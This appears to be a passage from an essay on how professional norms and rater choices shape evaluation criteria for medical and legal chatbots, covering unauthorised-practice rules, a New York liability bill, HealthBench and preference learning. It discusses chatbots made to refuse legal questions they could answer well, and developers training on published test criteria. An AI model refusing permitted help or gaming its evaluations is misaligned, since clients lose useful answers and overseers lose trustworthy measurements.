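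Some conflicts are about what the patient values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes the danger when a system that leans towards aggressive treatment gives advice about a patient who wants a conservative approach. Medicine's own norms support the patient, since adults who understand the choice may refuse treatment. Professionals should therefore have the final say on what a treatment does, and patients on whether they understand the explanation and which outcomes matter to them.

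### Norms that protect the profession

Professional norms can also protect the profession's income. American states generally restrict legal advice to lawyers. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, says that automobile clubs were giving their members legal help by the early 1900s. Soon after the Great Depression began, the American Bar Association set up a committee on unauthorised practice, and a wave of lawsuits largely ended this help.

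Andrew Ferguson of the US Federal Trade Commission raised a similar concern in 2024, when the commission settled with DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". He voted for the settlement but, in remarks quoted by Thomson Reuters, doubted that aggressively enforcing "lawyers' monopoly" against an accurate or honestly advertised system would serve the public.

Much of the harm falls on people who cannot afford a lawyer. Thomson Reuters reports that 92% of low-income people get no legal help or not enough. According to another of its articles, most people's choice is between an AI tool and nothing. The restrictions also affect charities. Hickey (2026), in *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, writes that organisations widening access to justice face more legal challenges when they use more automation or less supervision by lawyers. If lawyers write a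 rubric that rewards "consult a lawyer" and penalises specific advice, a tenant facing eviction may get an accurate answer that does not help her.

The reply is that these limits also protect clients. That tenant can lose her home over a missed deadline. A lawyer has to keep the tenant's secrets and can be sued or struck off for bad work. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and a court can order its maker to hand over the tenant's conversations, as the experts in the legal workshops warned.

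A New York bill aims to supply some of the missing accountability by making AI companies liable for harm when their chatbots do work reserved for licensed professions. A state Senate committee approved it unanimously in early 2026. Nicastro (2026), in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, sees it as protectionism, but clients have good reason to want compensation for harm. The bill could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse all questions about such work, including those they could answer well.

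A useful test of a rule for legal chatbots is whether it would still help a client who has no lawyer. Asking for missing facts, warning about deadlines and explaining that the conversation is not confidential all pass. Refusing to apply the law to her case helps only if she can get better advice elsewhere. Lawyers profit if chatbots refuse to do this and companies that sell legal AI profit if they agree, so neither group should decide alone whether chatbots should do it.

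### Remedies and what they cost

Wider recruitment brings in norms that developers would otherwise miss. The platform that Elhassan and colleagues studied already recruits across many countries. But recruitment does not solve the pooling problem, since the clinic doctors in the example already made up 30% of the raters and were still outvoted. Recruitment is also expensive, and the Kenyan project spent $25,077 on its 51 doctors' answers. Reliably detecting the difference between a group that prefers an answer 60% of the time and one that prefers it 50% of the time takes nearly 400 independent judgements from each group.

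Keeping each rater's judgements, along with their country, specialty and experience, is probably the best value. Storage costs almost nothing, but the judgements are more useful when more people rate each case. In HealthBench's data, 94% of items had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were one against one. Using five physicians per item would cost two and a half times as much as using two. Keeping these details also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who knows the Malaysian hospital could identify its only cardiologist.

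Developers can then use the disagreement in training. Hadfield-Menell's method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range for the scan would show the developer that some doctors find this answer excellent and others find it useless. The chatbot could then ask whether the clinic has a scanner. In experiments, the method detected hidden differences of this kind and made chatbots harder to trick into giving harmful answers. It doesn't show which group is right, though, and developers still have to investigate why the range is wide.

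A model that adjusts to its setting can avoid many of these conflicts. The cheapest way is to describe the setting in the prompt. The Kenyan researchers named the country and the kind of user, and a clinic could add what equipment it has. Training a model for each country costs far more, and developers must repeat it when a better starting model appears. Adjustment can also go too far. A chatbot told to follow local custom in Bangalore might recommend antibiotics for colds. Chatbots should adapt to local laws, medicines and language, but they should follow local habits that depart from the evidence only if a clinician approves.

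Client representatives can judge whether answers are understandable and deal with what people care about, but they often get a smaller role. Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, asked patient partners to confirm that the test questions were relevant, but left the scoring to anaesthesiologists and trainees. Involving patients more need not take long. The Bangalore interviews lasted less than ten minutes each, or at most about 33 hours for all 200 people. Finding the right people is harder, because a panel of graduates would have misrepresented what other patients wanted. The Bangalore researchers also read the conversations aloud, in several languages, to people who were not comfortable reading.

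Publishing the criteria lets outsiders find mistakes, as the Indian and Japanese teams did with HealthBench. But developers can also train on published criteria, and somebody has to keep them up to date. Adapting 79 conversations for Japan took five specialists, a review of each case by two other physicians and a final round of checks. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but they had to read them all to find the ones that needed it. Even then, the reviewers caught a few errors that looked like correct local details, such as a criterion that named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist in Japan.

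Developers could limit the training problem by publishing the criteria and keeping some test cases private. They could also state who wrote each criterion, where its author worked and which guideline the author used. This would add little to the cost and would let a Kenyan clinic check whether anyone working in similar conditions helped write the criteria.
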